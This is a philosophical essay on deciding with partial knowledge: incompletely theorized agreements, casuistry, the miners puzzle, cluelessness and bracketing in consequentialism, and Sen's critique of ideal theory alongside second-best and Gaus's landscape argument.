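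The comparison with equations also suggests why a partial answer may be enough. We cannot work out *x* from *x* + *y* = 10 alone, but if we add that *x* − *y* = 2, we find that *x* is 6. If instead we add only that *y* is between 3 and 5, we know that *x* is between 5 and 7, which is enough to show that *x* is more than 4. Similarly, almost every theory of justice allows a woman to keep a bicycle that she bought with her wages, so we can judge that a thief who takes it wrongs her without deciding how much tax she should pay.

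Dworkin asked only that people take "some care" to integrate a judgement with the rest of their convictions. He accepted that this would not prove the judgement true, and that two people might integrate their convictions perfectly and still disagree. He also said he usually began with a concrete legal problem and then found it essential to turn to theory. His disagreement with Cass Sunstein, another legal scholar, is largely about how soon a judge should do so.

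### Agreeing without agreeing why

Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, thinks that judges should stay at the lowest level of abstraction that will decide the case. They can then reach what he calls incompletely theorized agreements. For instance, people may support a law protecting endangered species because they believe that we have duties to nature, that ecosystems would become unstable without these species, or that obscure plants may provide medicines. They don't have to settle which reason is best. Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, observes that when people disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more particular.

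Judges often justify a decision without a complete theory by comparing the case with a clearer one. In one of Sunstein's examples, Smith traded a gun for cocaine, and a statute imposed at least thirty years in prison for using a firearm in connection with a drug sale. The Supreme Court held that Smith had violated the statute, partly because a gun bartered to drug dealers also endangers lives. Justice Scalia dissented, arguing that Smith had not threatened to shoot anyone, so his conduct differed from what Congress wanted to punish. Neither side needed a theory of criminal punishment, but each needed some idea of what the statute was for. The comparison could not settle the case by itself because the two sides disagreed about which similarities were relevant.

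Dworkin would say that a judge has to look further at exactly this point. Sunstein allows judges to be more ambitious when a case requires it, so the two differ partly in emphasis. In a later book on constitutional interpretation, Sunstein also used convictions about particular cases as "fixed points" for choosing between theories, and a critical review from the Independent Institute compares him to Hercules for this reason.

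Many of Sunstein's arguments are about courts rather than what justifies a belief. Judges have little time and must work with colleagues who disagree with them. When they avoid large theories, the losing side loses only the case and isn't told that its deepest convictions are false. These would be good reasons for a judge to keep quiet about a theory even if she knew it was true. Two of his other points bear more directly on justification. He says general theories of subjects like free speech are likely to be too crude for the variety of values involved. He also points out that people can know something is true without entirely knowing why. Someone can know that bee stings hurt without knowing any biology, and Sunstein thinks someone can know in the same way that slavery is wrong.

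Sunstein acknowledges that agreement does not guarantee a good result. The seven members of the US Sentencing Commission, whose work Stephen Breyer described, could not agree on how to rank crimes by how much punishment they deserved. They also had no evidence about how small differences in sentences would affect crime. So they based their guidelines mainly on the average sentences judges had imposed in the past. This filtered out extreme sentences, but Sunstein notes that past practice may have reflected ignorance or prejudice. If judges had routinely treated one group too harshly, the average would preserve the injustice. To recognize it, the commissioners would have needed some idea of what punishment is for, or at least of what should not affect it.

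### Eleven commissioners

Another American commission has become the standard example of agreement without a shared theory. In 1974, after several scandals, including the Tuskegee study, Congress established the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects of Biomedical and Behavioral Research. The commission had to recommend when researchers could use vulnerable people such as children and prisoners as subjects. Albert Jonsen, an ethicist and former Jesuit, was one of its eleven members, and the philosopher Stephen Toulmin worked with the group for several years.

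Toulmin (1982), in *Equity and Principles*, recalls that in almost every case the commission's members came close to agreement on quite detailed recommendations, as long as they took one difficult class of cases at a time and compared it with clearer ones. Many onlookers had expected chaos, and one supposed that the commission would decide "matters of eternal principle" by six votes to five, but its five scientists never opposed the six lawyers, theologians and other non-scientists as a bloc. Yet in Toulmin's words, "they could not agree why they agreed", because when they explained their recommendations, Catholics appealed to Catholic principles and humanists to humanist ones.

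Toulmin concluded that the members were surer of their particular judgements than of the principles supposedly behind them. He came to think that the principles mainly connected those judgements with each member's other commitments. He and Jonsen later defended this way of reasoning in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988). Casuistry starts from cases with a clear verdict and works towards harder ones by analogy. With research on children, a casuist might begin with a dying child whom only an experimental drug could save, and with a healthy child whom researchers want to infect with hepatitis. She would then ask which case Ruth's blood sample resembles more, and in what respects.

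Others describe the commission's work differently. National Academies notes that the commission gave arguments for its recommendations and set out the general principles behind them in its Belmont Report: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. Beauchamp, a philosopher who helped to write that report and defends a principle-based approach to ethics, says that the commission struggled with principles from 1974 onwards. The two accounts may be compatible. A Catholic and a humanist can both accept that researchers must respect persons, while disagreeing about why persons deserve respect. If so, the members shared some mid-level principles but no common foundation for them, as we would expect on Sunstein's view.

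The commission's experience shows that people can agree on difficult cases without first agreeing on a complete theory. It is less clear that this agreement shows the commissioners were right. Agreement can be good evidence for a verdict when people reach it independently. If three people each have a 70 per cent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and either answer was equally likely beforehand, their unanimous answer has about a 93 per cent chance of being correct. But the commissioners discussed the cases together for years, and all of them were professionals from the same country, chosen by the government, so they may have shared mistakes as well as insights.

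One commission's success also cannot show that reasoning from cases works better than reasoning from principles, since no second commission tried the other method on the same questions. Toulmin contrasts the commission's success with the public debate about abortion, in which each side asserted an unqualified right and neither could persuade the other. But people may appeal to principles about abortion because they already disagree about the cases. Sunstein points out that people often agree that murder is wrong but disagree about abortion, which is the reverse of what happened on the commission.

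Casuistry may also suit some questions better than others. A reviewer of *The Abuse of Casuistry* complained that casuists have often been insensitive to larger social questions, because individual cases are more obvious and immediate. Research on prisoners raises questions about both individual cases and society. The Belmont Report recognised that respect for persons seems to require letting prisoners volunteer, but also protecting them from pressure to do so. To decide between these, the commissioners had to find out what a prisoner gained by volunteering, and what his life in prison would be like if he refused.

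## Deciding without knowing all the facts or consequences

The commissioners had years to find out about prisons, but people often have to act before they can learn the most important fact. The right decision may then be one that nobody who knew that fact would make.

### Ten miners and two shafts

Kolodny and MacFarlane (2010) discuss a standard example in *Ifs and Oughts*. Floodwater threatens ten miners who are all in shaft A or all in shaft B, and the rescuers think the two equally likely. They have enough sandbags to block only one shaft, which would send all the water into the other. If they block neither, both shafts fill halfway and only the lowest miner drowns.

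| Action | Saved if the miners are in A | Saved if the miners are in B | Expected number saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Block B | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Block neither | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Most people think that the rescuers should block neither shaft. But someone who knew where the miners were would block that shaft and save all ten. The rescuers know that blocking neither is not the best act given the facts, and that blocking A has a 50 per cent chance of being the best. So people with partial knowledge should not simply try to guess what they would decide with full knowledge. A rescuer who did that would pick a shaft at random and save four fewer miners on average than one who blocked neither.

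The case also produces a puzzle:

1. The miners are in A or in B.
2. If they are in A, the rescuers ought to block A.
3. If they are in B, the rescuers ought to block B.
4. So either the rescuers ought to block A, or they ought to block B.

Each premise sounds true, yet the rescuers ought to block neither shaft. Kolodny and MacFarlane deny that we can always infer *q* from *p* and "if *p*, then *q*". *Response to MacFarlane and Kolodny on Modus Ponens* (2014) argues that the problem lies in the premises instead. A common version of that reply distinguishes what people ought to do given the facts from what they ought to do given their evidence. If the argument is about the facts, its conclusion is true but consistent with the claim that the rescuers ought to block neither shaft given their evidence. If it is about the evidence, the second and third premises are false, because the rescuers'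 evidence is the same wherever the miners are.

This distinction affects what a judge has to know. The dependence claim is true of what the rescuers ought to do given the facts, because the miners' location determines it, but false of what they ought to do given their evidence, because the location doesn't affect that unless they learn it. Ross, who thought that the right act is partly a fortunate one, was talking about what we ought to do given the facts, but someone who has to decide now needs an answer based on the evidence.

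If the rescuers knew where the miners were, they could save ten instead of nine, so finding out is worth at most one life. They should not try if two miners would drown in the meantime. A rescuer who hears tapping and becomes 80 per cent confident that the miners are in A should still block neither, because blocking A would save only eight on average instead of nine. She should block A only if she is more than 90 per cent confident.

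### Effects without end

The rescuers have two possibilities to consider and a sensible probability for each, but nobody has anything like this for all the consequences of an act. G. E. Moore argued in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that we therefore never know what our duty is. In outline:

1. An act is our duty only if it will bring about more good than any alternative.
2. The effects of each alternative continue without end.
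3. To know that an act is best, we would have to know all these effects and how good they are.
4. Nobody knows this.
5. So nobody knows that any act is their duty.

Moore's belief in organic unities makes the third requirement harder, since nobody could work out the value of a future by adding up the values of its parts. He thought that we could at best show that some acts are probably better than others, and even this requires some reason to think that distant effects will not change which act is better. He suggested that an act's effects become trifling as they spread. J. J. C. Smart, a later utilitarian, compared remote effects to the furthest ripples on a pond. Moore also advised people to keep to rules that are both generally useful and generally observed. Breaking such a rule might sometimes do more good, but a person is unlikely to know when.

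In *Cluelessness* (2016), Greaves explains why the effects of an act do not die away. Suppose she helps an old lady across the road. This slightly changes the timing of both their journeys, so they delay or hurry other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a few seconds' difference nearly always means a different sperm and so a different child. Everything that child and his or her descendants do is then partly an effect of helping the old lady, and most of these effects matter more than getting her across the road.

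Greaves denies that the good and bad effects are likely to cancel out precisely enough to be ignored. If helping the old lady is worth 1 and also has a million later effects, each equally likely to be worth +1 or −1, those effects will typically sum to about 800 in one direction or the other. The chance that helping her turns out better overall is then about 50.04 per cent. Greaves concludes that we can never be much more than 50 per cent confident that one act will have better consequences than another.

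James Lenman revived the problem in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000) as an objection to consequentialism, the view that only consequences determine whether an act is right. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare apply his argument to Hitler. By starting the Holocaust, Hitler dramatically changed which people would later exist, so if consequentialism is true, it is almost impossible to tell whether he acted wrongly. But it is obvious that he did, so consequentialism is false.

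An online reply that borrows Lenman's title, *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, argues that what matters doesn't depend on what we can keep track of. A consequentialist can say that total consequences are the standard of right action even though they are nearly useless as a guide, much like "buy low and sell high". This reply keeps the dependence claim but has to admit that we never know which acts meet the standard. That is uncomfortable to say about the Holocaust, and consequentialists have looked for a better reply.

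### Effects that cancel in expectation

The usual remedy is to compare expected consequences, as the rescuers did. Suppose that helping the old lady has a one-in-a-billion chance of leading to the birth of a tyrant who does a million units of harm. This lowers the expected value of helping her by 0.001. But as far as anyone can tell, walking past her is just as likely to lead to a tyrant's birth, so its expected value falls by the same amount. The difference in expected value between the two acts is still 1. Greaves argues that all such effects cancel out in the comparison of expected values, although the actual effects will almost certainly not balance.

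Lenman objects that this relies on the principle of indifference, under which we give possibilities equal probability when we have no more evidence for one than for another. Without restrictions, the principle leads to contradictions. If we know only that someone will take a book from a shelf, and that each book is a single colour, the probability that the book is red seems to be 1/2 when we list the possibilities as red and not red, but 1/12 when we list twelve possible colours.

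Greaves thinks the principle is much less troublesome for effects like the tyrant. Either helping produces the tyrant and walking past does not, or the reverse. The two possibilities are symmetrical, and it is hard to see how someone could be 90 per cent confident of one while admitting she has no reason to think it more likely. If the principle holds here, someone can judge that she ought to help the old lady without any idea of what will follow, because the effects she cannot foresee give her no reason to hesitate, however large they are.

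In *Clues for Consequentialists* (2014), Burch-Brown offers a different reassurance, arguing on statistical grounds that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences than others. One unkind act may turn out well, but people who habitually harm others could hardly count on good results. The argument works best for acts that belong to a clear pattern, and it faces a further problem when an act belongs to several patterns whose consequences seem to differ.

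### When the evidence points both ways

Greaves calls the old lady's case simple, because we have no reason to associate either act with any particular distant effect. In complex cases, we have several such reasons and they conflict. *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen, 2020) argues that such conflicts make it hard to defend many priorities of effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do as much good as they can. One example is the choice between the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides bed nets that save children's lives, and the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to critically ill children. Saving lives may increase the population, which could speed up economic development, but could also deplete resources or cause political instability. These possibilities aren't symmetrical, so the principle of indifference doesn't tell us to treat them as equally likely.

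Suppose the near effects of buying bed nets are worth +10 compared with keeping the money, and reasonable estimates of the expected value of the distant effects range from −100 to +100. The expected total then ranges from −90 to +110, so reasonable estimates differ on whether buying the nets is better than keeping the money.

Using the middle of the range to decide makes the answer depend on limits that are rough. With the middle at 0, the nets are worth +10. If somebody thinks of another way population growth could go wrong, and the lowest estimate falls to −130, the middle becomes −15 and the total −5. The donor would then have to keep the money because of a possibility that may be only a guess.

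Philosophers often represent such uncertainty by a set of probability functions, one for each reasonable way of assigning probabilities. Mogensen examines the maximality rule, on which an option is permissible unless some alternative has a higher expected value on every function in the set. On this rule, the donor may buy the nets or keep the money. Both options remain permissible even if the nets save five times as many children and their near effects are worth +50, since the total could still be anywhere from −50 to +150. The rule would require buying the nets only if their near effects were worth more than +100.

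The donor could also decide by learning a little about the distant effects. If the lowest estimate were −5 instead of −100, the total would be at least +5 and he should buy the nets. He only needs to know that the expected value of the distant effects is above −10, not what will happen in a thousand years. But even that is hard to know over such a long period. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that the problem affects more cases than Greaves thinks, because her distinction between simple and complex cases fails.

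In August 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum ran a competition for replies to cluelessness, the condition of having no adequate basis for comparing total consequences. It attracted 76 essays. Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, list Magnus Vinding among the winners. Vinding objects that the maximality rule lets a single outlying estimate overturn a preference. He suggests instead that one option can be preferable to another to some degree, and considers measuring this degree by dividing the difference between the midpoints of their ranges by the sum of the ranges' half-widths. If keeping the money has a value of exactly 0, the bed nets are preferable to degree 10/100, or 0.1. Raising their near effects to +50 increases this to 0.5, so the measure at least responds to the number of children saved. But the midpoint still depends on where the range ends, and Jesse Clifton, one of the judges,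 thinks that in practice the boundaries are hopelessly fuzzy.

Elliott Thornley's essay argues that even a clueless person can reject acts that are not best on any reasonable estimate. This may narrow a long list of options, but it does not help the donor, because buying the nets and keeping the money are each best on some reasonable estimates.

### Setting aside what nobody can judge

A donor who hears all this may reply that the nets save children and that nobody knows the rest, so he should go by the children. Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, try to turn this thought into a rule. The simpler of their two versions, bottom-up bracketing, has three steps:

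1. For each beneficiary, ask whether every reasonable estimate gives the same answer about which option is at least as good for that beneficiary.
2. Set aside the beneficiaries for whom the estimates disagree.
3. Choose whatever is best overall for the ones who remain.

In their example, a donation to the malaria charity gives one child a benefit of 10, and a donation to the wish charity gives another child a benefit of 1. A third beneficiary, representing the future, gets −100 if resources run out and +50 if they do not. The chance of running out is 30 per cent with the wish charity and somewhere between 30 and 80 per cent with the malaria charity. The expected total is therefore 6 for the wish charity and between −60 and +15 for the malaria charity, so neither is clearly better overall. Bracketing sets the future beneficiary aside and compares only the benefits to the two children, which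 favours the malaria charity by 10 to 1.

The rule gives many people the answer they wanted without requiring them to believe that distant effects cancel out or matter less. It also lets people make some decisions with partial knowledge, even when what they don't know is vast. The donor still has to know that he is clueless about the future but not about the children, which is much easier than predicting the future.

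Kollin and colleagues nevertheless reject bottom-up bracketing because it can recommend an option that is certain to do less good. Their example is abstract, but we can imagine a doctor with three patients who have the same infection. It may be strain X or strain Y, and the doctor has no idea how likely either is. Only one of two drugs is available for the whole ward, with the following benefits:

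| Drug and strain | Ann | Bill | Cara | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A, strain X | 1 | 10 | 0 | 11 |
| Drug A, strain Y | 1 | 0 | 10 | 11 |
| Drug B, strain X | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Drug B, strain Y | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

Drug A is better for Ann. Which drug is better for Bill or Cara depends on the strain, so bottom-up bracketing sets them both aside and selects drug A. Yet drug B does more good overall, whichever strain it is. Kollin and colleagues therefore prefer top-down bracketing, which is based on the largest groups for whom one option is clearly at least as good as the other. Here the largest group is all three patients, so the rule selects drug B. If there are several such groups and different options are better for them, the rule gives no answer.

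*Bottom-Up Bracketing* (2026), published under the pseudonym Impartial Partially, defends drug A on the ground that reasons to help come from particular people. Ann could complain if the doctor chose drug B, but neither Bill nor Cara can complain about drug A, because neither can say that drug B is better for them. Mogensen replies that this depends on how we pick people out. Suppose we call whoever would gain 20 from drug B Twiggy. Twiggy is Cara if the strain is X and Bill if it is Y, and drug A is certain to be worse for Twiggy. Even if one doubts that Twiggy is a person with complaints of her own, it is hard to believe that the doctor should give up 9 units of benefit, whichever strain it is, because she doesn't know which of two patients would receive them.

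### Whether bracketing can be right

Both versions assume that beneficiaries for whom the estimates disagree give us no reason to prefer either option, at least when grouping them with others cannot settle anything. Brian Hedden objects to a similar principle. He argues that the reasons on both sides may be strong without exactly balancing, so a small added reason for one option need not decide between them. Kollin and colleagues reply that there is no single correct model of how reasons are weighed, so Hedden is assuming what he needs to prove.

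Impartial Partially adds that we already ignore large distant effects when great benefit is exactly as likely as great harm. But in that case we know that the expected difference is zero. Under bracketing, we also ignore distant effects when we don't know this. Suppose that estimates of the distant effects of bed nets run from −100 to +1. Nearly the whole range is negative, but because the estimates disagree about whether the effects are good or bad, under both versions the donor should ignore them and buy the nets. Someone who accepted bracketing because the evidence about the future seemed evenly mixed might not accept this.

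Bracketing can also rank options in a circle. In an example from Kollin and colleagues, one person gets 2 from option *a*, 1 from *b* and 0 from *c*. Another person gets 2 from *a*, 20 from *b* and 10 from *c* if an event of unknown probability happens, and 10, 2 and 20 if it doesn't. When we compare *a* with *b*, or *b* with *c*, we cannot tell which is better for the second person, so we go by the first person and prefer *a* to *b* and *b* to *c*. But *c* is better than *a* for the second person by at least 8, which outweighs the first person's loss of 2, so we also prefer *c* to *a*.

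Someone with these preferences might make a series of trades that leaves them with a slightly worse version of what they started with. Kollin and colleagues add a step to their rule to prevent this. Before bracketing anything, a person who faces a series of choices should rule out every plan that involves choosing something clearly worse in its total consequences. This step sometimes requires people to choose against the ranking that bracketing gives the final outcomes.

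A more practical difficulty is deciding who the beneficiaries are. The donation will change who is born, so many future people will exist only if the donor buys the nets, and many others only if he does not. If not existing counts as a welfare level of zero, buying the nets is better for every happy person in the first group and worse for every happy person in the second. Bottom-up bracketing then cannot set these people aside, and the donor has no idea which group has more at stake. Kollin and colleagues suggest treating regions of space and time as the beneficiaries, which avoids the problem of identity. But a region's future matters because of who lives there, and it is not clear why the region itself should count. Anthony DiGiovanni, who co-wrote the paper, commented as a judge that he was pessimistic about whether the best-motivated versions of bracketing will guide action.

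Near and distant effects may also be hard to separate. A reader of an online summary of *Bracketing Cluelessness* pointed out that people who worry about the long-term future often think AI may kill many recipients of bed nets fairly soon. People who believe this cannot set the risk aside as a matter for future generations, because it also threatens the children the nets are meant to protect.

### Duties that do not depend on total outcomes

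A man who has promised to drive his neighbour to hospital probably won't be troubled by how little he knows about the long-term consequences. He ought to drive her because he promised, not because he expects the world to be better for it in a thousand years. Ross and many other non-consequentialists think a large part of morality is like this. If they are right, people often don't need to know an act's total consequences to judge whether it is right.

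Greaves doubts that non-consequentialism avoids the problem, because any plausible moral theory treats consequences as one important consideration among others. Even Ross included beneficence in his list of duties. A judge quoted in *Announcing Cluelessness Critiques Competition* makes the same point with an example. If we can save either two drowning children or one, we should surely save the two, other things being equal. A non-consequentialist has to explain why without counting the distant effects of all three children's lives.

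MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The Paralysis Argument*, contend that non-consequentialists are in a worse position than consequentialists. Many non-consequentialists accept that the reason against doing harm is stronger than the reason against merely allowing it, a principle that Unruh (2023), in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences*, calls the constraint against doing harm. Suppose a man's drive to the hospital changes the traffic, and so who is born, in ways that will eventually cause 100 deaths and prevent 100 others. For a consequentialist, these cancel out. But if causing a death counts twice as much as failing to prevent one, the drive scores −200 + 100 = −100. The same is true of almost anything else he might do, so on this view he should stay at home and do as little as possible.

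MacAskill and Mogensen agree that this is absurd. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the argument, they reject several objections to the effect that the man does not harm anyone in the relevant sense, because the deaths come about in ways nobody could trace and through other people's free choices. They find it most promising to accept a very demanding duty to benefit people in the long run, which would bring back the need to predict distant effects.

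But the absurd conclusion is also a reason to doubt that the constraint covers every harm an act contributes to. If its purpose is to protect people's bodies, as Woollard proposed, it is far from obvious that the man violates it by making strangers two seconds late. If it applies only to harms that a person could foresee or reasonably guard against, he has to drive carefully but need not worry about who will be conceived that evening. This restriction needs a defence, especially for risks we can foresee only in general terms, but it seems more believable than a duty to stay in bed.

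Avoiding a disaster can still matter more than keeping a promise. The man should not drive his neighbour to hospital if he has good reason to think that the trip will spread a deadly infection. But he has no such reason, and nothing connects this drive with any particular distant catastrophe. Even if unforeseeable effects count for something, they give him no more reason to stay at home than to go, so his promise decides the matter. By contrast, a health minister choosing between bed nets and clean water for a whole country may have promised neither, and has some reason to think that each would change the country in ways the other would not.

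## Judging reforms without knowing the ideal society

Whichever programme the health minister chooses, her country will still have slow courts, poor schools and corrupt officials. Some philosophers have thought that nobody can properly assess one reform of such a country without knowing what a country with no such faults would be like. Rawls wrote in *A Theory of Justice* that an account of the perfectly just society provides "the only basis for the systematic grasp" of the injustices people actually face. His remark suggests the following argument:

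1. One society is more just than another only if it is closer to perfect justice.
2. Nobody can tell which of two societies is closer to perfect justice without knowing what perfect justice is.
3. So nobody can tell whether a reform makes a society more just without knowing what perfect justice is.

### Everest and Kilimanjaro

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen rejects this conclusion in *The Idea of Justice* (2009). Knowing that Mount Everest is the highest mountain in the world does not help someone find out whether Kilimanjaro is higher than Mount McKinley. She needs the heights of those two mountains, 5,895 and 6,190 metres. Sen thinks comparisons of justice work the same way. In a lecture that shares the book's title, Sen (2008) compared the United States of the time, where more than 40 million people had no medical insurance, with a United States that had insured them and was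 otherwise the same. Neither would be perfectly just, but we can hardly regard them as equally just.

Some comparisons depend on an ideal. Judging a competition for the best copy of the *Mona Lisa* requires knowing what the *Mona Lisa* looks like, because a copy is good if it resembles the original. But it is doubtful that a society is just because it resembles some other society. Sen observes that a person who likes red wine best may prefer white wine to a mixture of the two, even though the mixture is closer to red.

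It is also unclear what "closer" means when societies can fall short in different ways. If one government jails journalists and another keeps a minority out of the universities, a description of the perfectly just society would show that both are at fault, but not which fault is worse. Sen makes this complaint about Rawls, whose principles protect several liberties without settling how to compare violations of one with violations of another. If somebody did supply a way of weighing these faults, we could use it to compare the two governments directly, without needing the ideal.

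A review of Sen's book in La Vie des idées questions the analogy with mountains because everyone compares mountains by height, whereas people who disagree about justice disagree partly about what to measure, such as liberty or collective happiness. This is a fair point, and anyone who thinks, like Dworkin, that we must interpret liberty and equality together will expect a good measure to be hard to find. But surveyors can know what height is without knowing which mountain is tallest. The objection shows that a judge needs some grasp of what makes societies more or less just, which she could have without working out what the most just society would be.

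Rawls may not have held the view that Sen attacks. Valentini (2010) argues that Sen's objections either misunderstand Rawls or make little difference. Rawls treated the injustice of slavery as a fixed point that any theory has to accommodate, so he can't have thought that people need the theory to see that slavery is unjust. Sen also acknowledges that we can already rank imperfect societies using Rawls's principle that inequalities must benefit the worst-off. The disagreement is therefore mainly about harder comparisons, where a defender of Rawls expects the ideal to help and Sen does not.

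Sen accepts that some of these comparisons may have no answer. In his best-known example, three children quarrel over a flute. Anne is the only one who can play it, Bob is too poor to have any other toys, and Carla made it. Suppose that three fair-minded adults each favour a different child, but all agree that giving the flute to any of the children would be better than throwing it on the fire. Of the six possible comparisons between these four options, the adults agree on the three that involve the fire and may never agree on the rest. They cannot identify the best option, but they still have good reason to stop anyone from burning the flute.

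### A step away from the summit

John Simmons replied to Sen in *Ideal and Nonideal Theory* (2010) that comparing two lesser peaks is not enough if we hope to reach the highest one. Their relative height settles which to choose only if both are on equally feasible routes to the summit. A climber who always walks uphill may end up on a foothill and have to come down, and to avoid this she needs to know where the summit is.

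Extending Sen's example of medical insurance shows how one reform can make a better one harder to achieve. Suppose a country persuades large employers to insure their workers. Millions gain, and the country becomes more just. But the insured workers now have less reason to vote for a public scheme that would cover everyone, and the insurance companies have more to lose from one. A campaigner who wants the public scheme might reasonably oppose the employers' scheme, even though she agrees it would be an improvement.

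So Simmons's point concerns whether to adopt the employers' scheme, a further judgement that depends on what the scheme will lead to. It does not show that the campaigner needs the ideal to compare the country before and after the scheme. The philosopher Ingrid Robeyns, in *Amartya Sen's Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice* (Crooked Timber, 2010), also objected that earlier choices affect which later ones are feasible. Sen answered that we should then compare whole paths through time instead of single moments, as economists do when they plan investments. The campaigner would compare the next fifty years with the employers' scheme and the next fifty without it. That is a difficult forecast, but one path can be better than the other even if neither ends in a perfectly just society.

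Simmons's argument also assumes that we can reach the ideal society. If we can't, no series of reforms will lead there, and it may matter a great deal which imperfect society is better.

### A polluting monopoly

In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published a theorem that creates difficulties both for people who rely on an ideal and for people who reform one thing at a time. They considered an economy that must meet several conditions at once to reach an optimum. They showed that if something prevents it from meeting one condition, meeting more of the others may not be an improvement, and the best arrangement still available may depart from those conditions too. The encyclopedia entry *Theory of Second Best* traces the idea to Vilfredo Pareto's work at the beginning of the twentieth century. *A Note on the Origins of The General Theory of Second Best* (Gradoz, 2025)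 reports that the economist Harry Johnson encouraged Lipsey and Lancaster to publish.

As a simple case, suppose that one company makes all the paint in a region and pollutes a river. The first tonne is worth about 100 to its buyer, and each further tonne is worth 1 less than the one before. Each tonne costs 20 to make and does 24 worth of damage to people who live downriver. One possible reform is to open the market to competitors, which drives the price down to the cost of production. Another is to tax each tonne by 24, the amount of the damage. The table gives the total benefit to buyers minus the costs of production and pollution. The tax does not count as a cost, since the government can spend the money.

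| Arrangement | Price | Tonnes sold | Benefit minus costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monopoly, no tax | 60 | 40 | 1,440 |
| Competition, no tax | 20 | 80 | 1,280 |
| Monopoly, tax | 72 | 28 | 1,176 |
| Competition and tax | 44 | 56 | 1,568 |

The best arrangement has both competition and a tax. Yet introducing either reform alone makes things worse. A monopolist sells too little paint, because it keeps the price high, while a company that doesn't pay for its pollution sells too much. The two faults partly cancel, so removing one of them leaves the other with nothing to offset it. (These totals ignore who gains and who loses. Someone who cares more about the people down the river than about the company's profits might rank the four arrangements differently.)

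A reformer who abolished the monopoly because the ideal market has competition would commit something like the additive fallacy. The same mistake is possible outside economics. A perfectly just society might employ no labour inspectors, because no employer would cheat, but a country that dismissed its inspectors tomorrow would become less just. In *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, David Wiens extends the theorem from policies to the principles behind them. If a society can't fully satisfy one principle of justice, it should not assume that satisfying the others more fully will improve matters.

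The theorem therefore does not support the argument for knowing the ideal. That argument's first premise was that a more just society is one closer to perfect justice, but the theorem shows that resemblance to the ideal can mislead. A regulator who can choose only between monopoly and competition, with no tax, needs just two numbers from the table. She can see that monopoly's 1,440 is more than competition's 1,280 without knowing that 1,568 is possible. But she does have to know about the river, because if she compares the two markets by price alone, she will wrongly choose competition.

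### Three institutions and nine points

Interactions can also trap a reformer whose comparisons are all correct. Imagine a country where village elders decide who may farm which land. The government could introduce written titles to land, courts that settle disputes about them, and a police force that carries out the courts' decisions. It can have any combination of the three, so there are eight possible arrangements. Let each have a score for how just it is:

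| Institutions in place | Number of arrangements | Score if the reforms depend on each other | Score if each reform helps by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Any one | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Any two | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| All three | 1 | 9 | 9 |

In the first set of scores, each new institution weakens the elders, but nothing can replace them until written titles, courts and police are all in place. A farmer with a written title can defy the elders but may still have no court to go to, and if there are no police, the stronger party ignores the court's orders.

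Suppose a reformer starts with none of the institutions, changes one at a time, and accepts a change only if it raises the score. She finds that adding titles, courts or police alone would lower the score from 5 to 4, so she rejects all three and stays at 5 permanently. Each of her comparisons is correct, and she would be wrong only if she concluded that 5 was the best the country could do.

Looking two reforms ahead would not help her, because two reforms together score 3, which is worse still. She might try the four-case test for an interaction, comparing districts with and without titles and with and without courts. Titles lower the score by 1 with or without courts, so she would find no interaction. If she assumed that the pattern continued, she would expect all three institutions together to score 2.

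With the second set of scores, the same cautious method succeeds. Whichever institution she reforms first, the score rises from 5 to 6, then to 7 with the second reform and 9 with the third, so all six possible orders end at 9. She doesn't need to know that 9 is the highest score, or that the third reform will bring a larger gain than either of the first two. More generally, if each reform in a set is an improvement whatever else is in place, a person who accepts every improvement will eventually make them all.

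With the first set of scores, the trapped reformer needed to know only that all three institutions together would be better than none. That arrangement happens to be the ideal in this example, but she did not need to know that it was. Suppose that a fourth institution, which nobody has thought of, would raise the score to 20. She would still have good reason to prefer 9 to 5, and she could learn about the better arrangement by visiting a neighbouring country that has titles, courts and police. If she can introduce all three at once, she only has to compare two arrangements, as Sen recommends, and he never limited such comparisons to societies one step away.

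### What we know about distant societies

Real countries have far more than three institutions, and nobody can visit most of the possible combinations. In *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016), the American philosopher Gerald Gaus argues that this makes the ideal a poor guide. He describes possible societies as a landscape in which height represents justice, an image that the biologist Sewall Wright had used in 1932 for combinations of genes. Similar societies lie close together. Gaus's reasoning is roughly this:

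1. The ideal society probably differs from ours in many of its institutions.
2. Institutions interact, so the effect of each depends on which others are in place.
3. We learn about these effects mainly from our own society and from others much like it.
4. So our judgements about justice are least reliable for the societies that differ most from ours, and the ideal is probably one of these.

Even people who agree on principles have trouble describing the institutions that would satisfy them. Followers of Rawls have favoured free markets, welfare states and socialism on the basis of the same two principles. Long-term prediction is also very poor. In research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, which Gaus used in later work, even the best human forecasters did little better than chance on social and political questions much more than five or ten years ahead.

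Another reason to distrust the society that looks best is that its estimated score is probably too high. Suppose that a thousand remote societies would all really score 5, and that a philosopher's estimates of them are right on average but have a standard deviation of 2. Her highest estimate will typically be about 11.5, because choosing the highest estimate favours societies she has overrated. The overestimate tends to grow as she compares more societies she knows little about.

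Gaus also argues that knowing the ideal would be both useful and possible only if the landscape were neither smooth nor extremely rugged. If it is smooth, like the second set of scores, people can reach the top by making local improvements without knowing where it is. If it is extremely rugged, societies that differ in only one institution may have completely different scores, so nobody can find the ideal by extending what they know about their own society. Even between these extremes, people must often choose between a fairly certain improvement nearby and an uncertain ideal that lies in another direction. Gaus thinks that someone who always pursued the ideal would have to put up with injustices they could have removed.

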